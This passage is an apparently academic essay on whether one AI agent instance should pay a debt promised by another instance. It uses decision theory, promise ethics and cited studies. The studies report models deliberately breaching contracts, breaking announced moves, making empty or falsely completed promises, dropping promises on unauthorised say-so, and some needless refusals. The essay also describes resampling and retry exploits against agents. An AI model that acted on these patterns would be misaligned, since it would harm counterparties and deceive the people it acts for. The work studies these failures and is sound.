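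A trained trait does not fit neatly into either category. An instance cannot revoke it during a conversation, so it looks like a mechanism. But people cannot switch off their preferences at will either, and those preferences come partly from upbringing. MacIntosh reports that Peter Danielson, another philosopher working on Gauthier, questioned whether the distinction was real, since preferences and mechanisms both select actions. MacIntosh replied that what matters is whether the disposition is isolated from the agent's other preferences or is part of an overall balance that favours cooperating.

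A developer can look at how a model reasons and acts when the debt is due. If its reasoning concludes that it should keep the money and it pays anyway, the trait looks like an isolated mechanism. If it treats the debt as a reason to pay, pays under many different wordings and weighs the debt sensibly against other concerns, the trait looks more like a preference. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what produced its answer, however. Most of the models that Shi and colleagues tested usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise when they broke one. Those models do not seem to have weighed whatever they had learned about promises against their other concerns.

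A seller who will be paid either way may not care whether the model pays because of a mechanism or because it prefers to, but the difference would matter if the model could get around its disposition to pay. On MacIntosh's account, an agent with a mechanism has reason to escape it as soon as the other party has cooperated, while an agent that prefers to pay does not. Instance B cannot rewrite its weights, but it might be able to pass the invoice to another program that never pays. A model that wants the seller to be paid would not look for such a program.

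### Rationality without a past

Gauthier's argument connects an agent's present choice to commitments the same agent made earlier. Instance B does not remember making a commitment, and it is doubtful that it made one. According to time-slice rationality, whether it did is irrelevant. Brian Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), defend versions of this view, which holds that what is rational for someone at a given moment depends only on their state of mind at that moment. What people know about their earlier and later selves is evidence, just like what they know about anyone else.

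Hedden supports the view with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a person and produces two perfect copies. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original, but it would be strange if the copies had to resolve this dispute before they could work out what to believe. This case is hypothetical for humans, but something like it happens with language models whenever two conversations run on the same weights.

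On this view, instance B has no special reason to be consistent with conversation A. It learns from the record that another instance made a promise, as a new employee might learn of a predecessor's promise from a file. If instance B cares only about the buyer's money, it should withhold payment. If it now cares about paying debts, it should pay, even though this preference came from training long before the deal. Time-slice rationality therefore conflicts with Gauthier's appeal to past commitments but is compatible with MacIntosh's changed preference. It also implies that a human buyer who clearly remembers promising is in the same position as instance B, because the memory alone would not make breaking the promise irrational.

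Critics might object that such agents do badly over time, since sellers who foresee that the agent will break its promise will not deliver. Hedden accepts that a series of individually rational choices can leave a person worse off, and compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between different people.

### What the decision theories recommend

Even if instance B considers only the buyer's money, whether keeping the promise is rational depends on how its choice is related to the seller's earlier prediction. Suppose again that the seller reads the buyer's policy correctly with probability *a* and delivers only if it predicts payment.

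In causal decision theory, an agent compares the effects of its possible acts. Nothing instance B does can change a past prediction. Paying would leave the buyer with 4 and withholding would leave it with 10, so instance B should withhold.

In evidential decision theory, an agent compares the outcomes it would expect on learning that it had performed each act. Paying would be good evidence that the seller had predicted payment and therefore delivered, but instance B already knows about the delivery, so it learns nothing new from this evidence and should again withhold payment. The result changes if instance B must authorize or refuse payment before it knows whether the seller has delivered, assuming the seller cannot see the authorization. The expected values are then those calculated earlier for the paying and withholding policies, so authorizing is better if *a* is above 5/7. A causal decision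 theorist would still refuse. If the chance of delivery is *d* whatever instance B does, refusing has an expected value of 10*d* and authorizing has an expected value of 4*d*.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may be running, or that others may be modelling, in several places. Under this theory, instance B should choose the output that would have the best results across all of those places. If the seller delivered because it had correctly worked out how this model treats its debts, then its prediction and instance B's choice both depend on the same procedure. Choosing an output is then like choosing a policy before the seller decides, so instance B should pay if *a* is above 5/7, even though it can see that the goods have arrived.

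| Decision theory | How the choice is linked to the prediction | Goods known to have arrived | Delivery still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The choice cannot affect it | Withhold | Withhold |
| Evidential | The choice is evidence of it | Withhold | Pay if *a* > 5/7 |
| Functional | Both depend on one procedure | Pay if *a* > 5/7 | Pay if *a* > 5/7 |

Functional decision theory favours paying only if the seller's delivery depended on how the model treats debts. Fixed weights help to create this dependence, because a seller who has studied other instances of the model has studied much the same procedure that instance B now runs. But the seller may have delivered for another reason, such as that most buyers pay or that conversation A had a friendly tone. In that case functional decision theory also favours keeping the money, so an agent that follows it is less reliable than one that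 simply wants to pay what it owes.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example that makes functional decision theory look much worse. An agent must take one of two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. A nearly infallible predictor put it there because it predicted that the agent would take the right one, which has a small fee. According to the theory, the agent should take the left box and die, because agents who take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. The agent in the purchase also accepts a loss it could plainly avoid, but there the prediction was correct and the loss is the ordinary price of a good deal, so paying seems much less absurd.

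Evidential decision theory can recommend paying after delivery if instance B has other deals to consider. Suppose the same firm has *n* other purchases under way, with deliveries that instance B has not yet heard about, and suppose instance B treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of what the other instances will do. At *a* = 0.8, the expected value of paying is 4 + 3.2*n* and that of withholding is 10 + 2*n*, so paying is better when *n* is at least six. A causal decision theorist would ignore these deals, because instance B's choice does not affect what the other instances do.

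Even a causal decision theorist might pay if the record could be fake. Suppose instance B may be in a test, where the seller will deliver only if it sees the model pay. Passing the test is worth at least 4 to the buyer, while paying in a real case costs it 6. If *s* is the probability of a test, paying is better when 4*s* exceeds 6(1 − *s*), which is when *s* is above 0.6. An agent with no memory may find it hard to rule out a probability that high. A clearly genuine record removes this reason to pay.

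These disagreements matter only if the buyer's money is all the agent cares about. If paying the debt is worth more than 6 to instance B in its own right, paying is the better act under all three decision theories. A developer that wants reliable payment would do better to train the model to value paying its debts than to teach it a decision theory and hope the seller's prediction meets the conditions.

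### Whether instance B owes the money

Someone may owe a debt even if paying it does not serve their interests. Moral philosophers disagree about why promises create obligations, and their theories differ on whether the agent who must keep a promise has to be the one who made it. They wrote about human promises, so the applications to instance B below are inferences.

According to normative-power theories, a promisor has the power to create an obligation simply by promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that H. L. A. Hart thought the promisee gains temporary authority over what the promisor does in the matter. David Owens grounds the power in our interest in having that authority. Both the right and the obligation belong to the parties to the promise. If the only promisor was the instance in conversation A, the seller gained no authority over instance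 B, just as one person cannot obligate a stranger by promising on the stranger's behalf. Joseph Raz, however, thinks institutions can also have such powers. A firm can therefore be the promisor, making the promise through conversation A and paying through instance B.

Conventionalist theories trace promises to a social practice. John Rawls's version requires people to follow the rules of a just institution if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. One of those rules is that whoever says "I promise to do X" in suitable circumstances must do X. This rule applies to the speaker, but because conventions are human inventions, a society could adopt another rule that later instances must honour what earlier ones promised. The condition about benefits is harder for instance B to meet, because it received nothing. The firm, however, received the goods and would take unfair advantage of the practice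 by keeping them without paying.

Some theories hold that breaking a promise is wrong because it exploits a shared practice. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, objects that these theories misidentify the victim. They imply that breaking a promise wrongs everyone who maintains the practice, but an unpaid seller has a complaint that bystanders do not, and only the seller can forgive the debt.

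Expectation theories give the seller a more central place. According to T. M. Scanlon, someone who intentionally leads another person to expect performance must perform if that person wants the assurance and both of them know all this, unless the other person releases them or there is a special justification. This principle, too, is about a person's own conduct. The instance in conversation A raised the seller's expectation, and it misled the seller if it had no grounds for its assurance. Because instance B raised no expectation, it would owe the money only if the two instances count as one promisor, or if both were acting for a firm that led the seller to expect payment.

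Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory emphasizes reliance. A promise invites the promisee to plan around it, and breaking it wrongs them only if their reliance leads to an actual loss. The seller would have such a loss if it weren't paid, since it spent 3 on goods that it would otherwise have kept. Instance B may therefore have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on having promised anything, because it knows that the seller relied on an assurance when it delivered and would lose out without payment. But this looks more like a duty not to exploit someone than a duty to keep one's own word.

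Expectation theories also face a charge of circularity. A promisee normally expects performance because the promisor has an obligation to perform, but on these theories the obligation exists only because of the expectation. Passi notes that the circle does not arise when the promisee has other reasons to expect performance. A seller with independent evidence that the model pays its debts would have such a reason. The disposition in the weights could then support the seller's expectation, which could support the obligation.

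A seller without such evidence may still have a valid claim. In one of Passi's examples, an artist accepts an unreliable friend's promise to help install an exhibition without believing that the friend will come. The friend would still wrong the artist by staying away. Passi explains this by treating a promise as an assurance about the parties' moral relationship, namely that failing to perform would wrong the promisee. A seller who thinks payment unlikely can accept this kind of assurance from the buyer. But someone must be able to give it, and an instance that will end in a few minutes can assure the seller of little about its own future conduct.

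### Firms, states and their earlier officers

Firms and states have long dealt with a similar problem. When a purchasing manager signs an order and then leaves the company, her successor finds the order in the files and pays the invoice. The firm made the promise through one officer and keeps it through another, and nobody thinks the successor promised anything or has to be the same person as the manager. Similarly, a new government ordinarily remains responsible for its predecessor's treaties and debts, even if its members opposed them at the time.

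Instance B's position in the purchase resembles the successor's. If the instance in conversation A had authority to order for the firm, the firm owes 6, and paying it is part of instance B's job. This holds even if one instance does not inherit another's moral obligations. If the order looked unauthorized, instance B would be right to ask questions before paying, as a successor would be if she found that her predecessor had charged a personal purchase to the company.

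Raz says the value of promissory powers needs a somewhat different explanation for institutions. He emphasizes that these powers give a person greater control over their own life, whereas their obvious value to a firm is that others will trade with it even though its staff keeps changing. A firm that uses AI agents needs this at least as much, because the agents acting for it may change with every conversation.

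The comparison with a firm does not extend to the model itself. A firm has property and a legal identity, so a creditor knows whom to pursue. Instances of a model share only their weights, which many unrelated customers may be using. An instance that works for a different firm owes this seller nothing, even if it is an exact copy of the one that placed the order. If the buyer switches to another company's model before the invoice arrives, the buyer still owes 6. Shared weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the debt to carry over. They can make instance B willing to pay, but the obligation depends on whom the instance in conversation A was acting for.

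If the agent in conversation A was acting for nobody, there is no firm to owe the money. Treating the model itself as the promisor, with each instance as a temporary officer, would require deciding what counts as the same model after further training and giving the model some way to hold money or make up for a broken promise. Until then, a seller who deals with an ownerless agent can rely on its disposition to pay but has no lasting debtor to hold to the debt.

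## What fixed weights hold constant and what they leave open

A seller who relies on a model's disposition to pay is relying on its weights. The weights determine how likely instance B is to pay given each input it could receive, but not whether it will pay this invoice. That also depends on which input it receives and what happens to its answer afterwards. People and software outside the weights determine both, and in the purchase the buyer's firm controls most of them.

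### From an input to a probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses its weights to compute a score from the input for every token it could write next, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The software repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

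The chance of a complete answer is the product of the chances of its tokens. If the input is *x* and the answer *y* consists of three tokens, then

π(*y* | *x*) = π(*y*₁ | *x*) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × π(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂).

Many answers amount to paying, such as "Payment approved" and "I have sent the 6", so the probability of payment, π(pay | *x*), is the sum of their probabilities. The weights and the software's settings fix these probabilities, but they do not fix which answer the software will draw unless one answer has probability 1. If π(pay | *x*) is 0.9, an instance that withholds payment has followed the policy just as much as one that pays.

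### What can change while the weights stay the same

The randomness depends partly on a setting called the temperature. The software divides the scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the next token determines whether the model pays, and at a temperature of 1 it has a 0.9 chance of writing "pay" and a 0.1 chance of writing "withhold", or odds of 9 to 1. At temperature *T* the odds become 9^(1/*T*) to 1. They are 81 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, a chance of about 99%, but only 3 to 1 at a temperature of 2, a chance of 75%. At a temperature close to 0, this model almost always pays, and a model whose scores slightly favoured withholding would almost never pay.

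Random sampling changes some models' answers more often than others'. In the one-shot games described earlier, Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times at a temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, compared with 22.2% for Qwen3-30B.

Random sampling also gives a dishonest firm a loophole. If instance B has a 99% chance of paying, the firm can run the same conversation 100 times and have a 63% chance of getting at least one refusal. It can then act on that refusal and discard the other runs. An honest firm could instead use repetition to make payment more likely. If each run has a 90% chance of resulting in payment and the software follows the majority of five runs, the chance of payment rises to just over 99%.

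The system prompt is the set of instructions that an AI product's operator places at the start of the model's context. One firm may tell its purchasing agent to settle debts promptly, while another tells the same model to protect the firm's cash. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a post on Vanderbilt Law School's website, summarizes an experiment showing that the effects of such instructions are hard to predict. He and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. In each case, a party to a contract had received a more profitable offer and could break the contract while fully compensating the other side. With no assigned role, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time, although every model correctly calculated the price at which a breach would pay. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Opus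 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 points and did not change GPT-5's.

The models also recommended breach more often when the contract included a liquidated-damages clause, which sets in advance what a party must pay for a breach. The increase was 8.9 points on average and 18.1 for Opus 4.1. Rizner notes that people react to these clauses in much the same way, apparently because they read a stated price as permission.

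The 96-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 is much larger than any of these shifts, so the choice of weights clearly matters a great deal. But the models were advising someone else, and the other side would lose nothing. Instance B would be acting itself, and the unpaid seller would lose money, so a model's rate here is a poor estimate of how often it would default on its own user's debts.

Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. If *z* stands for a possible piece of reasoning, then

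π(pay | *x*) = the sum over all *z* of π(*z* | *x*) × π(pay | *x*, *z*).

Suppose instance B's reasoning treats the debt as binding in 80% of runs and starts comparing payoffs in the other 20%. B pays 99% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second. Its overall chance of paying is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81%, even though its behavior is fairly predictable once we know which kind of reasoning it used.

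Some evidence suggests that agents' actions closely follow their stated conclusions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with the actions they took. A program that searched free text for the decision found mismatches in 26.4% and 22.0% of responses from two models. When the models marked their decisions with an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from the program misreading the text. If payments work the same way, an instance that defaults on a payment has usually first concluded that it should.

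Finally, software turns the model's words into actions. A firm can give instance B a payment tool, cap what the tool may spend or require a manager's approval, and each choice affects whether the seller gets the money. Tang and colleagues measured promises that fail because nothing in the set-up could carry them out, but a feasible promise can also need outside help. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when carrying out the steps itself. Having a separate program run the algorithm avoids these mistakes. A purchasing agent could similarly have the right rule about debts but lose track of which of forty invoices it has already paid.

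### A commitment as a pattern across inputs

Since training ended before this seller's deal, a commitment in the weights can only be a general pattern of paying with high probability whenever the input shows a valid debt that is due. Let *V* be the set of all such inputs, including every system prompt, wording and message history that might accompany the debt. Under a strict definition, the model is committed to degree *c* if π(pay | *x*) is at least *c* for every *x* in *V*. A looser definition would require only that the average probability of payment, over the inputs the model usually receives, is at least *c*.

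The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a model never pays when its system prompt mentions a cash shortage, which happens in one case in a hundred, and always pays otherwise. Its average is 99%, but its worst case is 0. The average is good enough for a seller whose buyers write their prompts without this exception in mind. It doesn't protect the seller against a buyer that has discovered the exception, because that buyer can mention a cash shortage every time. The seller then needs the strict, worst-case definition, at least for the inputs that buyer could produce. *V* is too large to test in full, so a seller can only sample it.

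Behaviour on one input can also be a poor guide to behaviour on another that seems to concern the same thing. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a test in which agents built on three models were asked how committed they were to complying with their rules, then put under pressure to break them. The agents expressed strong or absolute commitment in every run, but broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are low, but the declarations did not indicate which runs would fail.

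### What a 99% chance of payment amounts to

If the model has a 0.99 chance of making each of 100 independent payments, its chance of making all of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. To have a 90% chance of a perfect record, it would need a chance of about 0.999 on each payment. Whether this matters depends on who is relying on the model. The seller in the purchase needs only a chance above one half of being paid for its single delivery, so 0.99 is ample. A creditor whose whole arrangement collapses after one missed instalment is in a much weaker position.

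The calculation assumes that failures are independent, as they would be if each came from a separate random draw. But instances of one model share their weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Suppose 1% of sellers use an invoice layout that the model always misreads as fraudulent, and the model always pays the other sellers. Each seller sends 100 invoices, using one layout for all of them.

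| For one seller sending 100 invoices | Failures from random draws | Failures from the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Average number unpaid | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all are paid | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that none are paid | practically zero | 1% |

Most sellers do better in the second case, but one in a hundred loses everything, and resending the invoice does not help. A second human clerk might well spot the first one's mistake, but a second instance of the model given the same input has the same blind spot. Real models presumably fail in both ways, and a single average failure rate does not show the proportion of each.

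### Announced moves in games

The two experiments by Jerick Shi and his co-workers test whether models have any general tendency to do what they announced. The first used one-shot games and assigned announcements, and found a deviation rate of 56.6%. Much of that may reflect indifference to promises rather than a disposition to break them.

Shi and colleagues paired every possible announcement by the model with every pattern of announcements by the other players. A model that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance half the time in the three games with two options, and one time in six in the three games with six options. On average, it would therefore deviate in two-thirds of scenarios. Shi and colleagues do not compare their results with this rate, but it follows from their design. GPT-5-mini deviated in 66.7% of scenarios at every group size, the same rate as a model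 that ignored its announcements. Qwen3-30B deviated in only 29.4%, so its announcements evidently influenced its choices.

In about half of the 20,428 deviations, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the announcement. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. The reasoning openly discussed breaking the promise or treated the announcements as strategic in only about one deviation in six. However, the prompt asked for only a brief explanation, and some providers filter the reasoning that outsiders can see.

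The design may make the models look worse than they are. The prompt set their goal as maximizing their payout, and they faced no penalty for deviating from their announcements. Some deviations also benefited everyone. In one scenario, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model's assigned announcement is two fish, and the others have announced four each. The lake collapses and everyone gets nothing if the model catches the two fish it announced, but catching only one, which lets everyone keep their catch, counts as a lie.

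In the second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own announcements instead of being assigned them. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The table gives the share of moves that differed from the agent's announcement when all five agents used the same model.

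| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 27% | 97% | 98% |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 37% | 49% | 99% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 54% | 74% | 10% |
| Volunteering at a cost | 62% | 29% | 66% |
| Paying into a shared pool | 20% | 26% | 88% |
| Joint effort, rewarded by the lowest | 0% | 15% | 25% |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the lowest figure is Claude's and the highest is Llama's. Each model's own range is still very wide. Claude kept its word in all 1,000 moves in the joint-effort game but broke it in most moves in the volunteering game. An observer who had watched only one game would have badly misjudged how Claude behaved in the other.

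The restaurant game also shows that one situation can lead every instance to depart from its announced choice at once. Five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish and sharing its cost with the others. In the first round, all 100 Claude agents, five in each of 20 groups, ordered something other than what they had announced. This would practically never happen if the agents failed independently at Claude's average rate of 27%. In the second round, when their input included the results of the first, only 6% ordered something other than what they had announced, although the weights were the same.

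In the cases where models broke their announcements most often, the agents had already planned more than 90% of the breaches privately. The final prompt showed each agent its private plan again alongside its announcement, and when the two conflicted, agents mostly followed the plan. The rate of broken announcements is a poor measure of harm, though. Llama's agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than GPT-5.2's agents, who kept ordering the expensive one.

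Models also seem to differ in whether they treat announcements as binding. Llama tended to act as if the others would do what they had announced, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. When one Llama agent announced first in a restaurant group with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round and they earned 2.62. A disposition to keep promises will not make a model follow through on an announcement that it does not regard as a promise.

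Neither experiment includes anyone who has already kept their side of a bargain, as the seller in the purchase has. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates from the repeated games as estimates for deployed systems. But the results are evidence against assuming that a model that keeps its word in one setting will keep it in another.

### Contracts and workplace promises

Later work has used tasks closer to real business. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had three newer models carry out catering contracts in an 11-week simulation, with payment and production in alternate weeks. The supplier was a program that honoured the contract as long as the customer did. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, breached first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived, as a straightforward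 maximizer would in the purchase.

Yet the same model complied with the contract in 83% of its turns before any breach by the supplier. A game that begins and ends with a payment week has six payments, so a customer that made the first five and withheld the last would also comply 83% of the time. If each payment had instead carried an independent 17% chance of a breach, only about two-thirds of games would have contained one. The average compliance rate therefore does not show that the breaches came mostly where cheating had no penalty.

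The agents behaved consistently across inputs, as a commitment would require, but they consistently breached contracts rather than kept them. They breached about as often when the contracts were easy to fulfil as when they were hard. Breaches also remained common when the setting changed from catering to hotel cleaning or AI hosting. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate.

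However, a small change to the prompt changed how often agents breached first. Under the standard instructions to maximize their utility, agents breached first in 16% to 90% of games against a cooperative partner, across the models and both roles. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to breach first, or told the agents that they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the agents earned less. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90% rate therefore depends on its prompt as well as its weights. In a real purchase, the buyer would write that prompt and would gain by leaving out the extra instruction.

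The contracts in this part of the study were synthetic, so the models were not carrying out deals they had negotiated themselves. The simulation also had no courts or lasting reputations. The results are good evidence of what these models do when told to make money and left unsupervised, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary purchasing agent would do when its instructions mention the firm's reputation.

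Models can also break promises when they have nothing to gain by it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed six models in a simulated workplace chat. They wrote a promise into the chat in the agent's name, telling a colleague that the agent would do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when an agenda was final. When nobody cancelled the request, the models still failed to carry it out in 8% to 64% of runs, partly because one type of request left out information the agent needed.

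Other people's messages had a large effect on whether the agent kept its promise. When a colleague with no authority over the request told the agent not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Only the person owed the promise, or someone authorized by that person or by the operator's policy, can properly release the agent from it. If instance B behaved like these models, a note from someone in the buyer's office saying "no need to pay this one" might stop the payment.

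Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph to the system prompt explaining who may cancel a request. With this paragraph, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never dropped a promise because someone without authority told it to. But the smaller GPT-6 Luna wrongly carried out 49% of the promises that someone with authority had cancelled, up from 21% without the paragraph. When Luna also kept a written ledger of its promises and what had happened to them, it handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone.

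## How a promise made in one conversation can reach another

To pay the seller, instance B must be willing to pay valid debts and must know about this one. Training can create the willingness in advance but not the knowledge, because training ended before anyone agreed on a price.

A short calculation shows how strict this limit is. Suppose conversation A could have ended in any of *N* equally likely promises, each requiring a different payment, and instance B's input *x* is the same in every case. For each promise *m*, instance B has some probability π(*m* | *x*) of making exactly the payment that *m* requires. It makes only one payment, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Its average chance of keeping the actual promise is therefore

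[π(*m*₁ | *x*) + π(*m*₂ | *x*) + … + π(*m*_N | *x*)] / *N* ≤ 1/*N*.

With six possible prices and 1,000 possible sellers, *N* is 6,000. If instance B isn't told which promise was made, its chance of picking the right one is at most 1 in 6,000, however honest the weights make it. Thirteen bits are enough to identify the promise, which is less than two typed characters take up. The difficulty is getting those bits to instance B in a form it has reason to trust.

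| Channel | What carries the terms | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared rule | Only the weights and facts that both instances can see | The developer and whoever writes the two inputs | The terms were unusual, or the instances apply the rule differently |
| A record kept by the seller | A document outside the model | The seller | The seller forges it, alters it or uses it twice |
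| Notes or a memory tool | Text in a database | The buyer's firm | Nobody saves the note, or someone edits or withholds it |
| A summary in later prompts | Text at the start of each input | The developer or the firm | The summary is wrong, or some instances never receive it |
| Training on documents about the deal | New weights | The developer | The weights are no longer fixed, and the documents may be false |

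### Terms that both instances would work out alike

Instance B needs no record of the terms if it can derive them. Suppose the model has learned to pay a seller's published list price for whatever the firm has ordered. In conversation A, the model promises to pay 6 because that is the list price, and instance B checks the same list and pays 6. The seller could have relied on the model's rule alone, so the promise added nothing except perhaps reassurance.

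This fails when the terms differ from the rule. If the instance in conversation A negotiated a discount or agreed to a surcharge for fast delivery, instance B will pay the wrong amount. The list also doesn't show whether the firm ordered the goods, and a rule of paying for anything that arrives would encourage sellers to send unwanted goods.

Instances can also disagree when a rule calls for judgment, because each one samples its answer separately. Suppose the rule is to pay a fair price, and the model chooses 6 with probability 0.9 and 6.5 with probability 0.1. Two instances then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Setting the temperature close to 0 removes the randomness, but the instances could still disagree because one has read a negotiation and the other a delivery note.

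### A signed receipt

The seller remembers the deal and can repeat the terms in conversation B. But anyone can write "Your agent agreed to pay 6". If instance B paid every such claim, the buyer would gain 4 on each genuine deal and lose 6 on each invented one. It would gain overall as long as fewer than 40% of the claims were invented. But inventing a claim takes almost no effort, so that share would probably rise once people noticed that the agent paid.

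A digital signature makes the record much harder to forge. The firm's ordering software holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of a document. Anyone who has the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the text, but cannot produce a valid signature for a different text. The purchase could then work as follows:

1. In conversation A, the agent calls an ordering tool. The tool writes a receipt, "Order 4417: 6 payable to this seller on delivery", signs it and sends the seller a copy.
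2. The seller checks the signature, delivers the goods and attaches the receipt to its invoice.
3. The firm's software checks the signature, confirms that the goods have arrived and looks up whether anyone has already paid order 4417.
4. Instance B receives the receipt with the results of these checks and applies a rule from its weights, "honour valid receipts".

The rule existed before the order, and the receipt supplies what the rule could not contain.

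The model cannot carry out the third step alone. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden says he knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could check in its own forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. The model would need an outside tool, and someone would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with it. In the purchase, the buyer's firm runs the tool.

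The receipt therefore protects the buyer better than it protects the seller. If the seller changes the 6 to a 9, the signature no longer matches. If the seller submits the same receipt twice, the signature still matches, but the firm can detect the duplicate by checking its list of paid orders, which is itself a memory outside the weights. The seller has no similar check on the firm, which can remove the receipt from the input or never start conversation B.

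Suppose a genuine receipt reaches instance B with probability 0.98, the tool accepts it with probability 0.99, and the model then pays with probability 0.95. Multiplying these gives the seller about a 92% chance of payment. If a dishonest firm passes on only half of its receipts, the chance drops to 47%, below the 50% at which delivering becomes worthwhile, even though the model's disposition has not changed. A careful seller would want to send receipts directly to the agent, or at least hold a receipt that a court would accept.

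The buyer is also vulnerable, because a seller can talk to one fresh instance after another, none of which has access to the earlier conversations. If an instance agrees to a price of 9 in 5% of conversations, a seller who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a signed receipt for 9. The ordering tool could prevent this by blocking new conversations about the same item for a while, but it would then have to store a record of past conversations, which the model does not keep.

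### Notes that nobody writes

In many products, the agent itself has to save the terms. Tang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure that make a promise about later action empty:

- In a capability failure, no tool can perform the act, as when an agent without a memory promises to remember something.
- In a temporal failure, the act falls due when the agent is not running and nothing will start it.
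- In an agentive failure, somebody else has to act and the agent has no way to delegate the task.

The promise "We will pay on delivery" could fail if the agent has no payment tool, if the delivery doesn't trigger a new conversation, or if conversation A has no way to hand the job to instance B.

Tang and colleagues call a feasible promise "anchored" if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn, for example to save a note or schedule a task. Their test checks only that the agent made the call, not that its contents match the promise. An agent that promised to pay 6 and saved a note to pay 5 would pass, so a seller would want a stricter test.

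In five setups, Tang and colleagues gave their small open-weight models the same requests to do something later. The table shows the share of responses that contained an empty promise, meaning either a promise without the necessary tool call or a false claim to have already acted. Nobody had told these models what would persist after their reply.

| What the agent has | Failures |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
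| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a ticket system for reaching human staff | 23.7% |

Over half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, partly because people seldom ask chatbots to do things later. On requests from an existing collection of voice-assistant commands, the failure rate without tools was 26.2%, so the headline figure may overstate how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

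Telling the models about their runtime (the software that decides when they run and what persists between runs) nearly halved failures when they had no tools but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Telling a model that it will forget makes it less likely to promise, but doesn't make it use the tool that would let it keep the promise. A more forceful prompt, which told models to call the right tool or admit they could not help, cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools and by 25.2 points with a memory. With this prompt, however, models with a scheduler also refused 8.8 points more of the requests they could have fulfilled.

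A third fix checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones. Without tools, this cut failures by 42.5 points and added fewer needless refusals. But the rewriting only removes the promise and doesn't add the missing tool call. In the purchase, the seller would learn that the agent could not guarantee payment. That is better than being misled, but the two sides would still have no deal.

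Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate fell from 4.4% to 1.7% when it had information about its runtime. None of its 5,860 responses falsely claimed that it had acted. But when a scheduler was available, it made a scheduling call for only 34.8% of requests, often because it asked the user a question first. Better models seem to make fewer empty promises mainly because they make fewer promises overall.

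### Who can cancel the promise

A stored promise can also go out of date. The seller may forgive the debt or agree to a lower price, and instance B has to know whether the promise still holds. Wei and colleagues call the authority to cancel a promise "standing". The person owed has standing, and so does anyone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy. A manager doesn't have standing just because they outrank the person owed. If someone reports second-hand that the person owed has cancelled the promise, the agent should ask that person. If someone claims that the task has become impossible, the agent should check.

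Besides dropping a promise on a colleague's word, models can also carry out a promise after the person owed it has cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B did this in 69% of runs when there was no stated policy. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then performed the task a few turns later once the condition was met. In another test, the person owed the promise cancelled it, and a bystander then told the agent to go ahead. Without a policy, five of the six models obeyed the bystander in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

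Wei and colleagues gave some of the models the missing information piece by piece to see what helped. Stating the rule or naming the person owed reduced wrongful cancellations, but only a record of whether anyone with standing had released the promise reduced the opposite mistake, carrying out cancelled promises. When the agents kept this record themselves, four out of five models stopped making that mistake. A policy of "Honour valid receipts" therefore also needs an up-to-date list of debts, or instance B may pay a debt that the seller has already forgiven.

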